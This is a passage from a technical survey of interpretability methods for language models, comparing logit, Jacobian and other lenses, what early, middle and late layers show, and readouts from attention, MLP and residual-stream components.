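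In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) fixed their hypotheses and layers before collecting the test data. Their questions involve an unstated intermediate concept, such as Spain in a question about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. After a model answered correctly, three simulated agents gave the same wrong answer, and the model often switched to it. Ni and Zou then measured how often the intermediate concept was still among the top 100 words, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated concept.

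| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Llama-3.1-8B the Jacobian lens found almost nothing, scoring only 0.03. The result for Gemma, a small open model from Google, is the cleanest because the rule for selecting its layers did not use the logit lens. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, the researchers chose layers where the Jacobian lens had already done better on other questions.

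The Jacobian lens's advantage also depends on the cutoff. Without the cutoff, the logit lens still ranked the original concept above the unrelated one, by about as much as the Jacobian lens did in Qwen3.6-27B and by slightly more in Gemma. The logit lens's output therefore did reflect the concept, but ranked it too low for a reader to see. The Jacobian lens is better for a display that shows only a few words, but its advantage may be small or absent for software that compares the scores of two particular words.

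Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *iLens*, got more mixed results from five open models. They used five kinds of text task, four of which were also in Anthropic's comparison, and measured how often the concept was in the top ten, averaged over all layers. On multi-step facts, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens in all five models, for example by 24.5% to 11.3% in Qwen3.5-9B. Across all tasks combined, it led in only two of the five. On order of operations, where it had a substantial lead in Claude, it lost to the logit lens in four models.

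Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. A lens can score well under Anthropic's rule by showing a concept clearly at one or two layers, but it has to show the concept at many layers to score well on an average. The models are also probably much smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some may not compute the expected concept. Still, the disagreement is a reason to test the Jacobian lens on a given open model before assuming it is the better choice.

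The same researchers propose their own decoder, iLens. It passes the vector through the model's remaining layers but blocks attention to all other positions, so the result depends only on that vector. With iLens, a concept can appear to start much earlier. On image tasks with Qwen3-VL-8B, the correct concept first reached the top ten at an average of 31% depth with iLens, 68% with the logit lens and 82% with the Jacobian lens, counting cases where it never did as 100%. In Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 25%, 67% and 55%, in the same order. However, iLens performs more computation than the other two, so the later layers may have produced some of what it shows.

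It is also uncertain how much the Jacobian lens gains from including later positions. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* attributes most of the lens's measured lead over the logit lens to later positions, based on Anthropic's tests of different ways of building the lens. On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues scored how widely the hidden concept appeared across layers and positions. The full lens scored 18.7, a lens made only from the present position 17.1, and one made only from later positions 15.0. Keeping only the 20% of position pairs with the largest derivatives raised the score to 22.1, which suggests that much of the full average is noise.

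### The failed replication on GPT-2

In an independent test on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, the logit lens clearly outperformed the Jacobian lens. The main measure was how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. By that measure, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one.

This measure cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic's own comparison also ranks the Jacobian lens last at predicting the next token. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) shows how little the measure may reveal about hidden concepts. On Qwen3.6-27B, a Jacobian lens spanning 39 layers matched the model's top word only 2% of the time, but when given a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", it recovered "Italy", which the prompt never mentions.

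The GPT-2 test also measured how well each lens predicted tokens one to five places further on. This is a fairer test of the Jacobian lens, which includes later positions by design, but the logit lens again did better. In GPT-2 small the gap was 8 to 9 nats at every distance, so the Jacobian lens typically gave the correct token several thousand times less probability than the logit lens did.

Some of the failure came from how the Jacobian lens was fitted. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each passage improved its typical rank for the next token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, although the logit lens still did much better. A decoder that favours common words also scores better at predicting real text. The test didn't measure whether the lens could find intermediate concepts, so it doesn't contradict the results on Claude. But it shows that the Jacobian lens can predict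 upcoming text very poorly, even several words ahead, and it gives no reason to prefer that lens on GPT-2.

### Models that reuse their layers

Huginn, an open model with 3.5 billion parameters, has two opening layers, four core layers that it runs repeatedly, and two closing layers. With 16 repetitions of the core, a vector passes through 68 layers. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Huginn 100 arithmetic questions, such as (9 + 8) × 2, and decoded every step with both the logit lens and a "coda lens", which runs the two closing layers before the unembedding matrix.

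After the first three core layers, many of the logit lens's top five words were digits or other beginnings of numbers. After the fourth, almost none were, and the list contained words such as "unity" and "friendships". The coda lens showed the opposite pattern, with almost only numbers after the fourth core layer and almost none after the first two. A reader using only one lens would see numbers appear and disappear in every repetition and might think this rhythm was part of the model's calculation. Comparing the two shows that much of the pattern comes from the decoder. The researchers conclude that one has to check a lens separately for each layer.

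The Jacobian lens has a similar problem with such models. Wang and Reid found that on Huginn it works only when it is within about two repetitions of its target layer. They also studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times. A lens aimed at the end of the computation showed only punctuation during the first three rounds. When they aimed a separate lens at the end of each round, meaningful content appeared from the second round onward. So a Jacobian lens readout without meaningful content can mean that the lens's target is too far away.

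### What a vocabulary readout cannot show

All three lenses describe a vector with tokens from the model's vocabulary, so a concept without a token of its own appears only in pieces. The Jacobian lens shows "black" and "ext" when Claude considers blackmail in one of Anthropic's tests, and "phot" for a prompt that depends on photosynthesis. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens's success rate drops sharply as the hidden word takes up more tokens.

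Their template lens avoids this by averaging the model's activations just before each of about 12,700 common words. It finds "blackmail" directly and works about equally well for words of one to four tokens. But it needs a few hundred runs of the model for each word, and like the tuned lens it sometimes jumps ahead to the answer.

The vocabulary can also make some unusual concepts visible, as in Qwen, which has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. The replication in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* found tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" where the genre or context of a text was unclear, such as at the line break after a line of verse. The reviewer suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies have similar states, which a lens limited to single tokens cannot display.

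A model can also use a property without representing its name in a form the lens can read. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to continue a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. Claude chose "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readouts. When they instead asked which part of speech would come next, adjective-related words appeared at three positions in the same passage.

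To estimate how much of an activation such words can describe, the researchers approximated each activation as a sum of the lens's token directions, usually no more than 25 of them. This sum accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations at any layer. A list of top words therefore leaves out most of what distinguishes one activation from another.

Part of a vector can have a large effect even if it contains little of the variance. When the researchers split the vectors for individual concepts in two, the word-like part typically contained 6% to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, and swapped its choice for another item before it answered. When they swapped only the word-like parts, the new item was among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainder. Ostrow and colleagues prove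 that a direction the Jacobian lens favours can account for any share of the variance, because the lens selects directions by their effect on later layers, not by how much activations vary along them.

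## What early, middle and late layers of a language model show

In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2 without writing it down. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the Jacobian lens first shows "arithmetic" and "math". Deeper in the network it shows "nine", then "seven", and, in the last few layers, "edly", the token the model is about to write.

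For many prompts, a vocabulary readout shows noise in the lowest layers, ideas related to the text or task in the middle, and the next token at the top. The common rule of thumb "syntax early, meaning in the middle, output late" roughly matches these readouts, but it describes what the layers contain less reliably.

### Three bands in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues divide the model into an early band up to about 38% depth, a middle band from there to about 92%, and a late band. They call these bands sensory, workspace and motor, after a theory in neuroscience that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialised processes at once. Five measurements support the division:

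- **Similarity between layers.** The researchers tabulate how similar the lens's token directions are to one another at each layer, then compare the tables of different layers with a measure called centered kernel alignment. Rotating all of a layer's directions together does not affect the result.
- **Next-token accuracy.** This is how often the lens's top words include the token that the model itself ranks first.
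- **Peakedness.** Excess kurtosis, the average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ minus 3, is zero for a bell curve and high when a few words score far above the rest.
- **Persistence.** This compares how often the same word stays on top at nearby positions with how often that happens after shuffling the positions. A topic tends to persist, while a guess at the next token changes from position to position.
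- **Dimensionality.** This is the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture a given share of the variation among the lens's directions. If it is low, the directions for different words are crowded into a small space.

The similarity tables form three blocks, a large one for roughly the first third of the network, a larger one in the middle and a small one at the end. The other measurements change at about the same depths:

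| Measurement | Early band | Middle band | Late band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token accuracy | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Peakedness | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence | Near the shuffled level | High | Falls back toward the shuffled level |
| Dimensionality | Low | Much higher | Higher still |

These boundaries are approximate. The researchers measured 25 evenly spaced layers, about four percentage points of depth apart, so the late band contains only two of them. They caution that this spacing makes the transitions look sharper than they are, and that some models change more gradually. They also chose the late boundary after looking at the statistics, without first defining what separates an intermediate idea from an upcoming output.

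The middle band also varies with depth. In another experiment, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implied France without naming it. The model had to name either the country described or a different one. Using 63 such items, the researchers removed the lens's direction for the implied concept at different depths. Removing it at 75–92% depth made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it at 38–54% left naming almost unchanged, but made the model fail to avoid the implied word about five times as often. Removing a similar concept instead had a much smaller effect. A display that shows "France" at both depths therefore hides a difference in its role. In the lower part of the band, it can be information that the model uses to avoid saying the word, while higher up it is closer to an intention to say it.

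### A test of the boundary without the lens

All five measurements use the Jacobian lens. If the lens fails below 38% depth, they could all show a boundary there even if nothing important changes in the model. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which one measurement does not use the lens.

They took sixteen pairs of country names and forty sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In place of a country's embedding, they inserted a blend of two:

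blended embedding = (1 − α) × e_B + α × e_A

With α at 0 the input is purely country B, and with α at 1 it is purely country A. The researchers then measured how far the residual stream at that position had moved from its value for B toward its value for A. Writing h(α) for the residual stream at one layer, this share is

share(α) = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

In early layers, the share rises roughly in proportion to α, so the activation reflects the blend. From about 38% depth, the share stays near 0 or near 1 and switches abruptly between them at a threshold.

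The average could hide an even split between prompts that favoured one country and prompts that favoured the other, so the researchers also looked at individual prompts with the most ambiguous blend. In early layers, most shares were close to 0.5. By the middle of the workspace band, they clustered near 0 and 1, which means the activation had settled on one country in most prompts. The part of the activation along the lens's directions separated into two clusters earlier than the rest.

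This is good evidence that the 38% boundary reflects a change in the model and is not just an artefact of the lens. However, the change is gradual across layers. The researchers measured sharpness by how much α has to change for the share to rise from 10% to 90%, which would be 0.8 for a perfectly proportional response. The required change falls steeply between about 21% and 42% depth, so the transition takes up about a fifth of the network and starts well before the boundary. The experiment covers only country names.

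It also cannot establish that the early layers have nothing to show. When the input clearly referred to one country, that country's name began to appear in the lens after only a few layers. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know why the lens otherwise finds so little there. Early layers may mostly parse the text, or they may contain ideas in a form that the lens cannot decode because it relates each layer to the distant end of the network. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* makes the second explanation plausible, since a lens that favours consistent effects could miss early information that the model uses differently in each context.

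### Names in the first half of the network

A decoder that produces sentences can recover recognisable content from layers where a lens shows noise. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) demonstrate Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector into a second prompt and has a model describe it. They save the vector at "Wales" in the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" from every layer of a 40-layer model. The second prompt lists names with short descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", and ends with a placeholder. They insert each vector at the placeholder in the first layer, and the model continues the text with a description. Another language model then scores how closely this matches Wikipedia's description.

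The descriptions usually identified the right person, place or work before layer 20, halfway through the model. The exact layer depended on whether the name belonged to a person, country or television show, and on how many tokens it had. The model seemed to process the tokens of a name in reverse order. A description from an early layer at the token "Wales" may therefore fit only the end of the name, even if it reads fluently.

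The result shows that a decoder can recover Diana's identity from the first half of the network, but it only loosely limits when the original model had identified her. The vector enters at the first layer of the second prompt, so the model can process it through the whole network again. If the vector at layer 8 contained only enough clues to identify Diana, this extra processing in the decoder could complete the identification.

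This method can become less accurate on questions about an attribute, such as a country's largest city, when the vector comes from a later layer. Hussein and colleagues explain this drop as a shift toward predicting the next token. Patchscopes beat a trained probe in early layers on seven of eight reasoning tasks, but the probe did better in some later layers on four of the eight.

### From common words to an answer

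Gupta and colleagues describe early layers as statistical guessers. They used the tuned lens on four open models and grouped each layer's top predictions by how common the predicted token is. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of those early predictions had changed by the last layer.

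The researchers argue that guessing a common word is the best strategy before the model has gathered much context, and they report checks on the tuned lens to support this. But the common words may come largely from the tuned lens's constant, which is the same for every prompt.

Their evidence about later layers is stronger because part of it does not depend on a lens. They used multiple-choice prompts with the answers A to D and prompts asking whether a film review was positive or negative. With the tuned lens, the valid answers rose to the top of the list within the first half of the network, and the choice among them came later. The researchers then copied the vector at the last position of a review prompt into the same layer of a multiple-choice prompt. In early layers of Pythia-6.9B, the model still answered with a letter after this change. Beyond a transition point, it answered "positive"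 or "negative" instead. The transition came at about the depth the tuned lens had indicated.

A valid answer at the top of a readout may be only a default that appears regardless of the input. On the review task, the tuned lens ranked "positive" above "negative" on average until the last layer. A display of one intermediate layer could therefore show "positive" for a neutral or negative review.

The depth at which the final word appears also depends on the word. Function words and punctuation reached the top of the list in earlier layers than nouns and verbs. In answers with several tokens, such as the three-token "New York City" for "The Statue of Liberty is located in", the first token needed the most layers. Once the model had produced it, the later tokens appeared in much earlier layers.

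### Is there a decision layer?

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, propose that a multiple-choice answer becomes fixed at a particular layer. They gave four models 100 questions from each of four datasets and used the logit lens to rank the letters A to D at every layer. Their decision layer is the one at which the average rank of the model's eventual answer improves most. These are the results on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge:

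| Model | Decision layer | Depth | Accuracy before | Accuracy after the jump | Accuracy at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 56% | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 63% | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 69% | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 80% | 30% | 56% | 72% |

By this definition every model has a decision layer, since some layer always brings the largest improvement, so the interesting findings are how large the jump is and how consistently it comes at the same layer. In Qwen and Mistral, the decision layer was the same on all four datasets. In Llama it moved from layer 18 to layer 23 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and in Granite it moved by one layer.

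The word "decision" fits Qwen better than the other models. Qwen's accuracy on CommonsenseQA hardly changed after layer 25, whereas Llama's rose another 17 percentage points after layer 18. But even Qwen's pattern depended on the label format. When the researchers replaced the letters with Roman numerals on another dataset, accuracy rose from 57% after the jump to 77% at the last layer. The pattern was also weaker when Qwen wrote out solutions to mathematics problems, although its top token still tended to settle around layer 25.

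Accuracy near 25% before the jump could mean that the model has not chosen an answer yet, or that the logit lens cannot read the choice. The test counts only the standard labels, so it would miss an answer that the lens displays as "b" or "second". Curth and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because on their family stories the depth at which the logit lens could read the answers differed between model families but was consistent within each. Curth and colleagues suggest that training affects how closely the middle layers match the output's coordinates.

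Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal note that the larger models in the table have earlier decision layers and suggest that greater capacity is the reason. But each of the four models belongs to a different family, so differences between families could also explain the trend.

The decision layer generally stayed in place after LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights, and the researchers conclude that this layer is an intrinsic property of the architecture. Curth and colleagues also found little change with LoRA. But when they retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on family stories, the answers became readable much earlier, especially in the larger models. The architecture had not changed, so training must be able to move the point at which an answer becomes readable.

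### Do harder questions take more layers?

If models need more layers for harder questions, a display fixed at 60% depth could show the answer to an easy question and nothing useful for a hard one. The evidence is mixed. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that the second half of a model adds less to the residual stream than the first half, and found no sign that later layers combine partial results on multi-step questions. Curth and colleagues describe a study by Hu and colleagues that found no systematic link between difficulty and the depth a model uses.

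Curth and colleagues tested models on family stories because they could easily control the number of reasoning steps and every answer is one token. In most of the smaller models, the right answer started to appear at the same layer for easy and hard stories. In Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-Reasoning and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, it started to appear several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones.

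They also used activation patching to find the layer at which information about a relationship began to move from the word that expressed it to later words. This generally happened at an earlier layer in longer stories. The researchers describe the overall evidence for adaptive depth in ordinary pretrained models as limited. They suspect that Hu and colleagues missed the effect by averaging over many tokens and defining difficulty more loosely.

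The effect was clearer in models fully retrained on the stories, but those models could no longer handle general language and did worse on stories longer than those they were trained on. The safest conclusion is that difficulty can shift the readout by several layers in some larger general-purpose models.

### Middle layers as general-purpose representations

Another way to compare layers, besides vocabulary readouts, is to use each layer's activations as a summary of a text and test how well the summary works for other tasks. Skean, Arefin and colleagues did this in *Layer by Layer* (2025) with 32 tasks that involve classifying, grouping or ranking texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

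The best of many layers will often beat one fixed layer by chance, but chance would not explain why the best layers tend to lie around mid-depth. The researchers think middle layers have discarded much of the low-level detail but have not yet specialised in predicting the next token.

They also measured how widely the vectors for the tokens of a prompt spread out. With λ_i as the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between these vectors, and p_i as each eigenvalue's share of their total,

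prompt entropy = −Σ p_i × log p_i

A low value means that a few directions account for most of the variation between tokens. In models trained to predict the next token, the value drops markedly in the middle layers. It changes less in BERT, which learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. The drop also appears in image models trained to predict the next piece of a picture, so the researchers attribute it to the type of training rather than to language.

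In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) also conclude that brain-imaging evidence supports an advantage for intermediate layers. They reviewed 25 studies, most of which tested how well a linear map from a model's activations could predict people's brain activity during reading, listening or viewing. Neither kind of result shows that middle layers are easier for a person to read, because a vector that works very well for sorting documents by topic can still produce a confusing list of words.

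### Where the rule of thumb fails

*Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (2026) summarises an older version of the rule, from 2019 work that found surface features in lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning in upper layers. Much of this research used BERT. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) says that BERT's layers often follow the order of steps in traditional language-processing software. Both versions of the rule put syntax before meaning, but they differ on the depth at which each appears.

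Curth and colleagues cite one scheme that divides the layers into four stages and another that divides them into three. Differences in method make it hard to choose between them. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) points out that some studies measure a probe's accuracy, while others measure the similarity between layers or the shape of the activations. There is no reason to expect these measurements to give the same boundaries between stages.

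"Output late" is the safest part of the rule, since the last layer has to produce the next token. "Syntax early" is doubtful, because Gurnee and colleagues found strong grammatical information throughout Claude's middle band. A past-tense sentence raised the score of a probe for tense by six standard deviations there, although the word "past" remained far down the lens's list. They also found that, excluding features tied to the immediate output, at most about 15% of sparse autoencoder features at any layer lined up clearly with words in the lens. The features that aligned least were mostly for syntax and bookkeeping, such as one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. A middle-layer readout looks full of meaning partly because the lens leaves out this grammatical and bookkeeping information.

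A model's middle layers can show English words even when its answer is in another language. On one of Gurnee and colleagues' multilingual prompts, the middle layers of Claude show "opposite" and then "big" or "large" before the answer appears in another language. Gurgurov and colleagues cite similar results in other models, including Japanese models whose middle layers use English or Japanese depending on the target language. A reader could mistake the English words for a translation added by the display.

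Script is a surface property of text, but it can be easiest to detect near the output, the reverse of the expected order. Gurgurov and colleagues compared Hindi and Arabic sentences in their usual scripts with the same sentences in Latin letters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe could barely tell the scripts apart in early layers but did so almost perfectly in later ones, even though the script is obvious from the input tokens.

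Skean and colleagues found the middle-layer advantage in Mamba, which processes text without attention, so the advantage does not depend on the transformer design. But a single set of depth bands may not fit a model that runs the same layers repeatedly. Wang and Reid point out that the Jacobian lens is computed from the model's own derivatives, so its failures to carry information across layers can reveal something about the architecture. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large production models and do not know whether smaller models have an equally rich middle band, a weaker one or none.

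## Residual stream, attention output or MLP output

Two displays can draw on the same layer at the same token and still show different words, because they can use different activations from that layer. One display might use the residual stream as it leaves the layer, while another uses only what the layer's attention or MLP added to it.

### What each place contains

The residual stream is a running total, so a word at the top of its readout may come from the current layer or from one thirty layers earlier. The readout is therefore useful for seeing what information is available to later layers, but it is hard to tell from it what one particular layer did.

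An attention output holds what the layer has just moved in, mostly from earlier positions. Each layer has several attention heads working side by side. The output at position T is a sum over heads h and source positions t:

attention output = Σ_h Σ_(t ≤ T) α_h(T, t) × W_h x_t

Here x_t is the normalized residual stream at position t, W_h is a fixed matrix for the head, and α_h(T, t) is the head's weight on position t. A display can use this sum to show which words the content came from. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sums these terms over each of two parts of a prompt to compare how much each part raises a word's score.

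An MLP output holds what the layer computed from the vector at this position alone. It is also a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by one neuron (one number in the MLP's expanded list). In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small design and named its neurons and attention channels by the predictions they contributed to most. Only 0.1% of them promoted a single token. Most promoted a grammatical group, such as first names or units of measurement, so the top word in a component's readout may be one member of a group. Only 1% or 2% of neurons in the first few layers contributed to enough predictions to describe, compared with 95% in the last layer.

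Oskin points out that Pythia models run attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input, so the MLP's input does not include the output of attention in the same layer. Gemma 2 normalizes the attention and MLP outputs before adding them to the residual stream, so a display has to take each vector after normalization to show what the layer added.

### A word's score as a sum of contributions

Since every component adds to the residual stream, the final score of a word splits into one term per component. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. The final residual stream h_L is the embedding h_0 plus every layer's attention output a_l and MLP output m_l. In many recent models, the final normalization divides h_L by its root mean square ρ and multiplies each number by a learned gain γ. If u_y is the row of the unembedding matrix for word y, and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number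 by number, then

logit(y) = u_y · (γ ⊙ h_L) / ρ

Substituting the sum for h_L gives

logit(y) = w · h_0 + Σ_l (w · a_l + w · m_l), where w = (u_y ⊙ γ) / ρ

Each term is the direct contribution of one component. The scale ρ depends on all the components, so the method holds it at the value it had in the run being studied. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes the same step for LayerNorm, an older form of normalization that also subtracts the mean. With the scale fixed, the terms add up to the real logit, apart from any constant offset in the normalization or the unembedding. A designer can check the code by comparing this sum with the real logit.

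*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the formula to the margin, the difference between two candidate answers' logits. The margin is often more useful than a single logit, because a component that raises every word's logit equally does not change any probability. In the Qwen model the paper studies, it takes 14 attention heads to account for half of the direct effect and 46 to account for 80%.

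### One layer with two correct readouts

The three-word model from the section on the logit lens shows how two places in one layer can disagree. Its last layer changes the residual stream from (3, 4) to (0, 10), which makes "Rome" the top word. Suppose that the layer's attention output is (−7, 9) and its MLP output is (4, −3). Normalization halves the final vector, from length 10 to length 5, so it also halves every contribution:

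| Component | Vector | "city" | "Italy" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and layers 1–2 | (3, 4) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Layer 3 attention output | (−7, 9) | −3.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Layer 3 MLP output | (4, −3) | 2.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Total (the model's logits) | (0, 10) | 0.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

A logit lens on the residual stream after layer 3 gives "Rome" 72.7%, while a logit lens on the MLP output of the same layer gives "city" 98% and puts "Rome" last, at 0.1%. Both readouts are right, because the MLP lowers the score of "Rome" but the other contributions to the residual stream outweigh it.

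The 98% doesn't measure how much the MLP matters, since the lens would show the same figure if the MLP output were a hundred times smaller. A signed contribution, such as −1.5 for "Rome", reflects the output's size and is usually better to show for a component.

The contributions account exactly for this run, but they do not predict exactly what would happen without the MLP. Just before the MLP, the residual stream is (−4, 13), and the lens gives "Rome" 86.1%, so the MLP lowers the probability of "Rome" by 13 percentage points. According to the table, removing the MLP should also raise the logit for "Rome" from 5.0 to 6.5, but just before the MLP it is only 4.78. The vector is longer without the MLP, so normalization shrinks all the logits more. The margin between "Rome" and "Italy" does change in the expected direction, falling from 1.84 before the MLP to 1.00 after it. For this reason,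 Oskin recommends measuring removals by the margin. On the original GPT-2, raw logits made the effect of removing components appear to have the wrong sign.

Even the margin can credit a component that has no effect on the output. Suppose a component adds (0, 2) to a stream of (0, 8). The formula assigns it 1.0 for "Rome" and 0.8 for "Italy", but (0, 8) and (0, 10) both normalize to (0, 5), so the output doesn't change. *READ* (2026) addresses this problem in a video classifier by ignoring the part of each contribution that only lengthens or shortens the stream. This correction removed 32% to 44% of the direction along which the simpler method measures contributions.

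### Letter counts that models encode but do not report

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) compared read points within layers to find out why language models miscount letters. It tested base and instruction-tuned versions of six fairly small models released in 2024: Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models completed prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the correct answers were divided evenly among 1, 2 and 3.

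Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing, though the instruction-tuned versions reached about 40%. The base Qwen and Gemma models nearly always gave the same answer, usually "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

The residual stream nevertheless contained the counts. Linear probes at the last token of the word could predict how many times a letter occurred, with over 80% accuracy at most layers on words outside their training data. They could do so whether or not the model then answered correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, so some of the information had not reached the position where the model has to answer.

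To see what happened there, the researchers applied the logit lens to the residual stream before each attention part, before each MLP and after the last layer. At each point they calculated

gap = P(the answer the model finally gave) − P(the right answer)

An increase between the first two of these points in a layer comes from attention, and an increase from there to the start of the next layer comes from the MLP. On about 100 prompts that the model got wrong, the average increases were:

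| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP of the second-to-last layer | 4 points | Negligible |
| Attention of the last layer | 9 points | 0.2 points |
| MLP of the last layer | 8 points | 7.5 points |

A display that drew on the residual stream only between layers would have shown that the last layer widened the gap in both models, but not that attention caused about half of the increase in Qwen and almost none of it in Llama.

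Datta and colleagues conclude that late components suppress the right answer. The gap alone can't establish this, because it also widens when the wrong answer gains probability and the right one loses none. They report separately that Qwen's last layer raises the probability of its habitual answer by about 30 points. If both sets of figures describe the same prompts, the right answer must have gained probability too, since the gap grew by only 17 points. A late increase in the gap was also likely because the researchers selected cases in which the final answer was wrong, so the gap had to be positive at the end, whatever it was before.

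Activation patching offers some independent support. In Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers copied the output of one late attention head from a run on the original prompt into a run on an altered one. This moved the model away from the original prompt's correct answer by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two runs. They found no single head that carried the letter count to the end of the prompt.

### Feature dictionaries for the three places

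The place on which researchers train a sparse autoencoder affects which kinds of feature it finds. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on attention outputs, including those of all 12 layers of GPT-2 small. Three kinds of feature kept appearing:

- Induction features continue a sequence from earlier in the text. One is active on "black" if "blackboard" has already occurred, and it raises the score of "board".
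- Local context features track something nearby, such as being inside a question.
- High-level context features track the subject of a passage, such as pets.

All three depend on information from earlier positions. The researchers knew of no induction features in MLP dictionaries and suggest that these features occur only in attention. They sampled 30 features per layer of GPT-2 and judged about 80% of them interpretable. They took the activations just before the attention layer's final linear step, where each head's output is still separate, so a display can show which heads and which earlier words made a feature active.

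Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) trained dictionaries on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which made it possible to compare all three in the same models. In a middle layer of the 9B model, the reconstruction error for attention outputs rose with position in the text until about the hundredth token. For MLP outputs, it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. The researchers suggest that attention does more as context accumulates, while MLPs do a lot of local work, such as detecting short sequences of words.

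Features from the residual stream can represent any of this, and a label at layer 20 may refer to something that has been in the stream since layer 5.

Lieberum and colleagues found that the three kinds of dictionary left about the same share of their activations' variance unexplained. When they put the reconstructions back into the running model, however, those of the residual stream harmed its predictions most. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in the newer Gemma 3 models. Lieberum and colleagues attribute the greater harm to the residual stream being the only route from earlier layers to later ones. A single attention or MLP output is a small part of what the stream carries, so even a large error in it does limited damage. A greater loss from a residual stream dictionary therefore doesn't show that its labels are worse.

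Attention outputs have a different weakness. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that they vary along fewer directions than the residual stream does, and that their dictionaries contain many more dead features (ones that almost never activate). In one comparison at layer 7, 85% of the attention features were dead, against 2% of the residual features. An attention dictionary can therefore contain far more features than a reader will see labels for.

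### Transcoders for a single layer

A dictionary trained on MLP outputs describes what the MLP wrote but not what caused it to do so. A transcoder covers both. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines the single-layer version as a sparse dictionary that encodes an MLP's input and reconstructs its output:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), estimated MLP output = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector x is the MLP's input, and the function σ sets most entries of z to zero. For each feature, a row of W_enc gives the input pattern that activates it, and a column of W_dec gives the vector it adds to the output. A display can use the row to show why the MLP added something and the column to show what it added.

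Researchers have disagreed about whether this advantage of transcoders comes with worse reconstructions. On Gemma 2 2B, Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders harmed the model's predictions more than MLP-output dictionaries did at equal sparsity, the reverse of an earlier result on GPT-2 small. They could not rule out differences in training methods or an error in their own code as the reason for the discrepancy.

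Two later comparisons favour transcoders, though neither used an ordinary language model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model built so that its MLP outputs are sums of a few known vectors. An MLP-output dictionary had 3.8 times the error of a transcoder and recovered the known vectors less accurately. *DifFRACT* (2026) tested an image generator and found that transcoders did as well or modestly better in all six settings. McDougall and colleagues improved transcoders for Gemma 3 by adding a direct linear path from input to output. Whatever passes along that path has no feature label, so a display that lists only the features leaves it out.

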